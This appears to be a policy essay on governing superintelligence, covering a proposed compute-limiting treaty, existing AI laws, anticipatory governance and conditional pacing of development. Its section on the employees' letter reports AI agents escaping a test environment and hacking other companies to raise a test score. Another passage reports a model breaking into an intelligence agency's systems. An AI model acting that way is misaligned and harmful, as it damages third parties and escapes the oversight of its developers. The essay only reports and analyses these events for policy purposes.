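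**Training limits.** The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Companies could use up to 10^22 operations without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to submit their code and data in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10^24 would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. That ceiling is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities.

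A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on five trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 operations, and inspectors could approve the run. Training it on six trillion tokens would take 1.08 × 10^24 operations, which would be illegal. The table compares this model with a much smaller one. The last column shows how long each run would take on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume.

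| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Treatment | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^22 | No permission needed | 4 days |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | Needs approval | 9 days |
| 30 billion | 5 trillion | 0.9 × 10^24 | Needs approval | 1.8 years |
| 30 billion | 6 trillion | 1.08 × 10^24 | Illegal | 2.2 years |

The extra trillion tokens would probably make little difference to how dangerous the larger model was. Any numerical limit has this problem, but inspectors can measure operations far more easily than danger. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and chose a low ceiling to leave a margin for error. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations and would have been illegal. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling. People could keep using these models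 but couldn't train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

**Chip registration.** Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, place it in a facility open to inspection, and list its location and contents in a register. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members of the treaty would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it.

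**Monitoring.** Inspectors would then use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the registered chips were doing. Slower cables between chips could make it hard for a data centre to train a large model while still letting it answer users' questions, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

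**Research limits.** Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without permission. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

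The draft therefore prohibits or controls research on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, although some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because a limit on chips alone would become steadily less effective.

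Countries would first respond to a violation with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to disrupt the project, and the wording is broad enough to cover sabotage or military force. This threat may be credible against a small country, but much less so against the United States or China, since either could veto a decision by the Council. If one of them broke the treaty, the other would have to choose between confronting a nuclear power and starting its own project.

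The treaty would probably last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving control problems over several years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

### Use bans and arms treaties

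AI law already includes prohibitions, though they are narrower than a ban on superintelligence. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety purposes. It also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

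These bans are easier to define than a ban on superintelligence because they cover particular uses of AI. A court can decide whether an employer used software to read workers' emotions without deciding how intelligent the software was. But the bans are weak against a government that wants to entrench itself, because the Act lets the police use live face recognition in public places for some serious cases and exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A ban on development would deny the strongest systems to the state as well as to companies, if the state obeyed it.

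Arms control is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. They exchanged data on the weapons' locations and carried out hundreds of inspections. The United States and Russia had met the limits by the end of 2001.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapon but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

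The draft AI treaty would limit both chips and research on algorithms. The chip limits are more likely to hold, because inspectors can find and count large data centres as they can missile silos. Research on algorithms is more like biology, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and claim to be working on something harmless. However, the chip limits depend on the research limits to remain effective.

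A ban on superintelligence would also have to work better than START I. If Russia had hidden ten missiles, the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads would hardly have changed. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The treaty they propose would therefore have to prevent every violation, and no arms treaty offers a precedent for meeting that standard.

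### What a ban would cover

Critics say that legislators cannot ban what they cannot define. The proposed definitions do differ considerably. Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

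| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | Could a 2026 model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Not yet |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Arguably yes |
| ControlAI's draft bill | AI that could seriously damage British security by defeating or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Possibly |
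| Scher and colleagues | AI with superhuman abilities that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Probably not |

Reason's objection is a fair criticism of the American bill as its sponsors summarise it, because current models match most people at many kinds of mental work. ControlAI's definition avoids comparisons with human intelligence but may also cover existing systems. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A prosecutor could argue that a model with this ability can "circumvent" an intelligence service.

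Scher and colleagues have the best answer to the problem of defining superintelligence. They propose a treaty that would treat anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, so no court would have to decide whether a model was superintelligent. This replaces a vague definition with an arbitrary but measurable one. Like a speed limit, which sometimes punishes careful drivers, the rule would sometimes punish harmless projects.

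### Whether a country could cheat

A country might keep some of its chips off the register. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the illegal threshold of 10^24 operations in about 12 days, so a country could break the treaty with a cluster that might go undetected.

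That would not necessarily be a disaster, because the ceiling is low and the model would be weaker than many that already exist. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, and in that time an employee might report it or an agency might notice its electricity use. The margin would shrink if researchers secretly improved their methods. Verification is therefore more convincing as a way to catch a large project within a few years of signing than as a permanent guarantee.

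Existing models may be a bigger problem. The treaty concentrates on training and lets companies keep running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues justified this by observing that, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. They also warned that governments would need more intrusive controls once merely using a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, which suggests that models are close to this point or have already reached it. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict the use of the strongest models as well as the training of new ones.

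### What the world would give up

Superintelligence might cure diseases and make everyone much richer, so a long ban could lead to many preventable deaths. Supporters of a ban reply that specialised systems could provide many of these benefits. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement, says there is "simply no need" to pursue superintelligence to get the most from AI, but nobody knows whether he is right. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice some benefits.

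Whether delaying superintelligence would save lives overall depends on how many deaths superintelligence could prevent and how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, but a 20-year delay would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. During the delay, 20 × 20 million = 400 million people would die whom superintelligence could have saved. The lower risk of extinction would save 5% of eight billion people, also 400 million on average. The delay would clearly be worthwhile if it removed nearly all of the risk, but not if it reduced the risk by only one percentage point and only people alive today counted. Including future generations would strengthen the case for delay considerably.

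The case for a ban therefore depends on both how dangerous superintelligence is and how much safer the world would become during the ban. Scher and colleagues expect researchers to use the time to solve the control problem. But they would have to do so without building the systems they most needed to understand, and some of their experiments might count as restricted research. Without progress towards the conditions for lifting it, a ban could become permanent by default, though people who fear dictatorship more than accidents may find that acceptable.

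### Bills and official positions in late 2026

No major government supports a ban, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill for one in the United States on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. In March, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards.

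*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several AI company employees endorsed the September bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had asked for more government oversight, which is a much smaller request than a ban.

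In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a superintelligence bill on 8 September. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills from individual members very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of Sobel's bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and that they also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

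The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but it has not dismissed the danger. In February a government spokesman, Lord Leong, told the House of Lords that some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers were also exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026). The campaign continued in October, when the Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate to call for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026).

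## The case for anticipatory governance

No major government supports a ban on superintelligence, and companies continue to build more powerful models. In the meantime, supporters of anticipatory governance want governments to learn how the technology works, hire people who understand it and acquire the legal powers to intervene.

Some advocates of steering AI think a ban is impossible as well as unpopular. In *AI*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Upadhyaya (2026) argues that nobody can stop AI development because the economic and military incentives are too strong and America's adversaries will not slow down. Upadhyaya thinks governments can still steer it if they act before AI systems become too autonomous to govern, and recommends that the United States and India agree on capability thresholds, rigorously test any model that passes one, and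 limit the use of such models in especially sensitive areas.

The claim that nobody can stop AI goes beyond the evidence, because advanced chips come from so few factories. But the case for anticipatory governance holds even if a ban is only unlikely, since governments would still need a policy for the years without one. Rivalry also makes steering AI harder. A government that refuses to pause for fear of China will be tempted to waive a test that delays an American model. Upadhyaya also wants governments to treat frontier AI as a national strategic asset. That could bring AI companies closer to heads of government, and an alliance between them is one of the more plausible routes to extreme power concentration.

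### From nanotechnology to AI

Anticipatory governance developed around nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2003 Congress passed a law that supported American nanotechnology research and required attention to its social effects, including through regular public input. The National Science Foundation then funded a research centre at Arizona State University, where Guston worked. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008), a handbook chapter that Guston co-wrote, based the approach on foresight, engagement and integration.

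*The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes how this worked in practice. For foresight, the centre's staff wrote short scenes about possible future products, asked scientists to correct the technical errors, and used the scenes to start discussions. They also ran workshops for researchers, one of which led a team working on early disease diagnosis to change its research focus. For engagement, the centre brought together citizens in six American locations in 2008 to deliberate about human enhancement. For integration, it coordinated twenty studies in which social scientists worked alongside laboratory researchers.

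These activities depend on one another. Citizens need plausible futures to discuss, and scientists need to know what citizens value before they can take it into account. The results suggest that the method can influence researchers, although the evidence comes from the people who ran it. The method did not give anyone the authority to stop a project. Guston acknowledged this by asking who would hold a national citizens' forum "with the goal of directly influencing policy".

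The centre also received only $6.2 million of the roughly $13 million it asked for, so it dropped two of its four research themes. One was equity and political economy, which would have been the natural place to study who gained power from nanotechnology. The centre later added a new theme on equity.

Frontier AI is a harder case than nanotechnology. Much nanotechnology research relied on public grants, so the government could require grant recipients to consider social effects. A few companies develop frontier models with private money and keep much of the work secret. They have little reason to let social scientists into their laboratories unless the law requires it.

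### The OECD's five elements

The OECD turned anticipatory governance into a framework for governments. Perset and colleagues apply its five elements to AI in general. Each element would need to be more specific for frontier models.

1. Guiding values: Governments agree on principles, and developers build them into their systems from the start. The OECD's own AI principles, which 42 countries adopted in 2019, include respect for democratic values. A regulator would have to turn this into something it could test, such as whether a model refuses to help its own developer rig an election.
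2. Strategic intelligence: Officials monitor current developments and explore possible futures. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor does the first of these by scanning news reports, which are unlikely to reveal a powerful model that a company uses only internally. Officials would need confidential information about such models and about how much research the company had handed over to AI.
3. Stakeholder engagement: People who may feel the effects of a technology help to shape decisions about it. Perset and colleagues say officials should consult citizens only when the answers can still influence the decision. For a frontier model, that probably means before the company trains it.
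4. Agile regulation: Regulators experiment and revise their rules. In a regulatory sandbox, for example, a company tests a product under supervision, typically for about six months, while the regulator waives some legal requirements. This suits a start-up better than a frontier laboratory, whose models could be dangerous during the test itself.
5. International cooperation: Countries share information and make their rules compatible. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would need the United States or China to share what it knew.

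The OECD's expert group on AI futures identified 38 potential risks, and the ten it prioritised included the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. But its corresponding policy solution, to "mitigate excessive power concentration", restates the aim without saying how to achieve it.

### What European experts expected

The survey by Ojanen and colleagues gives some idea of which of these capacities matter most. It was a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that maps disagreements instead of trying to resolve them. The researchers invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 took part. Of these, 22 answered the first questionnaire in April and May 2024, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Participants rated statements on a five-point scale and explained their reasons.

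The experts wanted much stronger governance of AI than they expected. About 86% thought strong global governance by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. Nearly half favoured severe restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years, but 9% expected them. Ojanen and colleagues call this difference a "desirability-probability gap". Most of the experts (81%) also thought that AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years.

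When asked what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as technology changed, 84% of respondents rated sufficient resources for regulators as important, compared with 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI and 50% for regulatory sandboxes. The experts therefore cared more about enforcement than about how the law is drafted, which supports the case for building capacity, but only 18 people answered the question. EU policymakers also made up about a quarter of the second-round panel, and they may favour larger budgets for regulators. Ojanen and colleagues reply that companies also benefit from legal certainty, but companies can want clear rules without wanting well-funded regulators.

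Four-fifths of the panel rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. The panel was more divided on regulating chips and computing power directly, which 58% supported and 21% opposed. Some respondents worried mainly about losing control of advanced AI, while others thought this concern distracted from more immediate harms. One argued that safety alone was too narrow an aim because concentrations of power were "the major risk".

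The panel strongly supported public computing infrastructure and stricter competition law as remedies for concentrated power. It was less enthusiastic about helping Europe build its own AI giants. One expert saw no reason why a European company would serve citizens better than an American one under the same competitive pressures, and preferred a public laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

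### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock think governments can prepare without first deciding which experts are right about the future. Winter and Bullock rest their strategy, radical optionality, on four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. By this they mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
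2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such important military uses.
4. Building the institutions to do this takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock reject both strict precaution and regulation based on prediction because of the second premise. They support the third premise by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would let private individuals buy without restriction.

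The first and fourth premises are harder to reconcile. If transformative AI arrives in three years and a competent regulator takes five years to build, preparation alone leaves a two-year gap. Someone could accept all four premises and conclude that governments should slow AI development until they are ready. Winter and Bullock would answer that slowing down has its own drawbacks and that authoritarian countries would continue developing AI, but the four premises do not establish either claim.

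The word "radical" refers to how much Winter and Bullock think governments should spend. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could be worth a thousand times its cost. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and has a 5% chance of helping. It breaks even if the benefit when it helps is $200 billion. To be worth a thousand times its cost, that benefit would have to be $200 trillion, which is more than a year of the world's economic output. Preventing a catastrophe could be worth that much, but a single new office or reporting rule will usually change the odds of one only slightly. The case for spending $10 billion is still strong without the thousandfold claim.

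**Reporting duties.** Winter and Bullock want companies to publish some safety information and give more sensitive details to the government in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a rule of this kind, covering safety tests and the security of model weights (the trained parameters). Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A similar rule could help detect a concentration of power if it also required companies to report who could use their strongest internal models and whose instructions take priority in those models.

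Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Winter and Bullock support a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect whistleblowers who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Such protection imposes little burden and could expose a plot early. It will become less useful as AI takes over research from employees.

**Flexible definitions.** In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, R1. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock infer that regulators should be able to update definitions without waiting for a new law. They accept that this gives unelected officials more discretion and recommend that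 elected politicians oversee them closely.

Governments need their own experts to test models and to judge what companies tell them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does this testing, has about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give it a permanent legal basis and more money. Because the government cannot match private salaries, they also propose a reserve corps of outside specialists it could call on in an emergency.

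**Security standards.** The government would publish voluntary standards for protecting models against theft, and could require companies to meet them before they receive federal contracts. This would make it harder for a foreign dictator to steal a powerful model. It would also help the company that built the model keep its advantage, so better security may need to come with more outside scrutiny.

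These measures mostly concern information, which does not disperse power by itself. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list because governments might abuse those powers. They also suggest a law forbidding officials to use AI systems that too readily carry out illegal orders. That proposal addresses concentrated power more directly than anything else in the essay.

### The record of regulating early

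Winter and Bullock support their preference for waiting by comparing two historical cases. The American government mostly left the early Internet alone, which looks good in hindsight. By contrast, it regulated digital home taping through the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the law soon became obsolete.

The 1992 Act is a poor example of regulating before a technology exists, because digital tape recorders were already on sale. Record companies feared them. The chairwoman opened a congressional hearing in March 1992 by explaining that the machines made "virtually perfect copies", according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Digital Audio Recording* (1992). *Digital Music Wars* (2000), a law review article, describes the Act as a compromise between the electronics and recording industries. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) explains that under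 this compromise, sales of digital recorders raised money for musicians and other rights holders, and consumers got permission to copy music for personal use.

The bargain failed because Congress tied it to a type of machine that few people bought. In 1998 the record companies sued the maker of the Rio, a portable MP3 player. Gonzalez, in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc*, writes that new Internet technologies had "blindsided" the companies. A federal appeals court held that the Rio was not a digital recorder as the Act defined one, so its maker owed nothing. This is good evidence for flexible definitions but weaker evidence against early regulation. The mistake also did little harm, since people bought different machines.

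The Internet is not a clear example of leaving a new technology alone either, because Congress legislated early in the industry's favour. In 1996 it passed a law, usually known as Section 230, that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The law predates Google and Facebook and still applies to both. This approach encouraged innovation, but it also allowed a few companies to become extremely powerful, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. People worried about concentrated power therefore have reason to hesitate before treating the approach as a model.

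Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and others point the other way. In 1990 Britain banned scientists from keeping human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Nobody could keep one alive for nearly that long until 2016, so the limit did not affect anyone's experiments for a quarter of a century. The limit held, and British embryo research continued under licence, though Parliament had to revise its definition of an embryo after scientists learned to clone animals. Winter and Bullock themselves mention the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that restricted chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Governments signed it before scientists had settled every question about the damage, and they made it possible to tighten the limits later.

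The successful rules restricted an outcome or an activity and let somebody revise them, whereas the recording law depended on a forecast about which products people would buy. Legislators could write a rule on frontier AI either way. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because a badly designed levy on tape recorders is easy to abandon, but nobody can undo an extreme concentration of power once it is entrenched.

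### What the law already requires

California, New York and the EU have each passed laws specifically on advanced general-purpose models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has one too, and that the three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law | Main duties | Who it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
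| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious safety incidents | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
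| EU rules on general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Document each model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risk | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Developers below the law's revenue threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers write their own safety frameworks and, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, can be penalized for breaking them. This gives developers a reason to promise as little as they can. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also tiny for the largest firms, since OpenAI plans to spend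 that much on compute about every ten and a half minutes in 2026.

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition focuses on weapons, serious crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. It would probably not cover an executive who used an obedient model to plan a bloodless coup. But the law does require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to send summaries to the state. These summaries may alert officials to a powerful system that a company uses but does not sell. The law also sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, a small step towards spreading access.

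New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, but it gives companies less time to report most incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. A regulator with its own staff could learn more about them than an attorney general who acts only when something goes wrong. Like SB 53, the Act is about safety and does not limit how much power a developer may accumulate.

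The European Union's rules are much stronger on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. A company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Code of Practice asks its signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, so the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* slightly overstates the gap when it lists power concentration among the risks that fall outside the AI Act. The Act's explanatory text exempts some models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so a company should not be able to escape the rules by keeping its strongest model to itself. Those obligations require companies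 to assess and reduce risk, but they do not limit who may command the model.

American state laws on AI may not last. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan federal draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would block state rules on model development for three years while creating a federal framework. Winter and Bullock accept that federal law should eventually replace these state laws, provided Congress first decides what to put in their place. Whether the draft meets that condition depends on how much the federal framework would require.

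### Whether preparation is enough

Critics can fairly say that foresight changes nothing unless somebody has the authority to act on it. In California, for example, state law sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Officials could conclude from a company's report that its new model was dangerous and have no power under SB 53 to stop the release. Winter and Bullock would say that the state now has better information for writing such a power. That is true, but a new law would take time. Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up.

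The Centre for Future Generations suggests making foresight more useful by combining scenarios with specific numerical projections. A government could then say in advance what it would do if, for example, AI were carrying out half of a company's research. This would also bring back some of the reliance on prediction that Winter and Bullock want to avoid. A government can write a rule that takes effect at a measured threshold without forecasting when that threshold will be reached, but someone still has to choose which measurement to use.

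A second weakness is that regulators get most of their information from the companies they regulate. Moses argues that developers' risk reports consistently understate threats and leave out important information. One expert in the European survey complained that companies in Britain had promised the government early access to models for testing and then failed to provide it. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. It attributes past capture in nuclear power to regulators who were not separate enough from the technology's promoters, and it recommends building independent expertise.

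Lobbying can also weaken a law before a regulator can enforce it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that this happened to SB 53. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), adds that late amendments reduced the number of employees the law protects. Winter and Bullock confirm that its specific protections cover only staff responsible for dealing with catastrophic risks. An engineer who found a hidden loyalty while doing other work might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a suspected breach of some other rule.

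Independent audits are the obvious response, and California has begun to prepare for them. One new law lets the state approve auditors whom companies may hire, and another creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether to require independent verification, auditors inside companies and a way to shut models down. The order could lead to much stronger rules, but until the legislature acts it is only further preparation.

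The most serious objection is that preparing can become a reason never to act. Governments can always commission another study or hire another expert, and meanwhile companies and ministries become more dependent on the technology. A reader commenting on a short version of the essay by Bullock (2026) observes that deciding when to use an option is harder than creating it. Winter and Bullock say that governments should regulate if dire risks to public safety begin to appear, but they do not say how serious the evidence would have to be. Two officials could both support radical optionality and still disagree for years about whether it was time to regulate.

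Preparation also depends on institutions that can keep their experts and their independence. Another of Bullock's readers points to a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that allows the president to dismiss at will members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. An agency that loses its senior staff after every election will struggle to build knowledge over ten years. Its leaders may also hesitate to report that the president's own use of AI has become dangerous.

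Bullock replies that preparation is better than the status quo, even for people who want stricter rules. This is convincing because a government would need inspectors, confidential reports and trustworthy tests to enforce a ban, and these would take years to develop. The argument fails only if politicians accept preparation as a substitute for restrictions they would otherwise have passed. That is not yet much of a danger in the United States, because a ban has so little support in Congress. It could become one after a serious accident, when a promise to study the problem might satisfy the public.

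## The case for conditional limits on the pace of development

Governments can guard against endless preparation by deciding in advance what would make them act. Doctors who run drug trials often agree, before the first patient takes the drug, how many serious side effects would stop the trial, so that nobody has to decide later with money and reputations at stake. Supporters of conditional limits want a similar rule for AI. Companies would keep developing AI until a measured capability or risk passed a threshold, and would then slow down or stop until they met a stated condition.

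A conditional limit combines prohibition's willingness to halt development with anticipatory governance's reliance on measurement and inspection. Unlike a full ban on superintelligence, it restricts nobody until someone reaches the limit. It also suits slow institutions, which Amodei compares in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A slow legislature could still pass the limit in advance, and it would then apply without a new vote when someone reached it.

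### The employees' letter

The idea gained support inside AI companies in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

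The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to "some point in the future" when AI may be advancing too fast. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments must prepare before then or they will be unable to coordinate. But the letter did not include a threshold for slowing down, so two people could sign it and later disagree about whether the time had come.

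The signatories acknowledge that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would be better off cooperating but each person gains by defecting. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep going even if it were certain that its rivals had stopped, so only a penalty could hold it back. But a company that fears an accident might prefer to stop as long as everyone else does, and would then mainly need proof that the others had stopped. The letter fits this second case better, and if its signatories speak for their employers, reliable inspection may matter more than heavy fines.

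A company can pause development on its own for a while. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July incident forced the company to pause training. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models again in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It is much less clear how long any company would maintain a pause while its rivals caught up.

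### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more detailed scheme in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under the legislation he outlined, frontier laboratories would have to assess the risks of their models and let outsiders test them. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and the government could block training it considered too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

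The resident evaluators would help with a weakness of current transparency laws, which leave regulators dependent on what companies choose to tell them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Monitoring compute could reveal a concentration of power in progress, for example if a laboratory moved most of its chips from serving customers to running a private model. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave, which is a good reason to put the arrangement into law.

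The waiting period would have its largest effect during an intelligence explosion. Suppose people do most of the research and a laboratory takes 270 days to produce each new generation of models. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 360 days and slow progress by a quarter. If AI did the research and each generation took only 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to 120 days, cutting output from about twelve generations a year to three. These figures assume that work stops completely during the wait, but staff could continue working with older models, so the real delay would be shorter.

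A fixed wait gives inspectors time but does not require them to find evidence of safety. When the 90 days end, the company may proceed unless the government uses its power to block training. That power is therefore the real limit in Amodei's plan. Its use depends on what officials judge too risky, and they would be under pressure to let the country's leading company continue.

### Limits that move

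Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web described their 30 November proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

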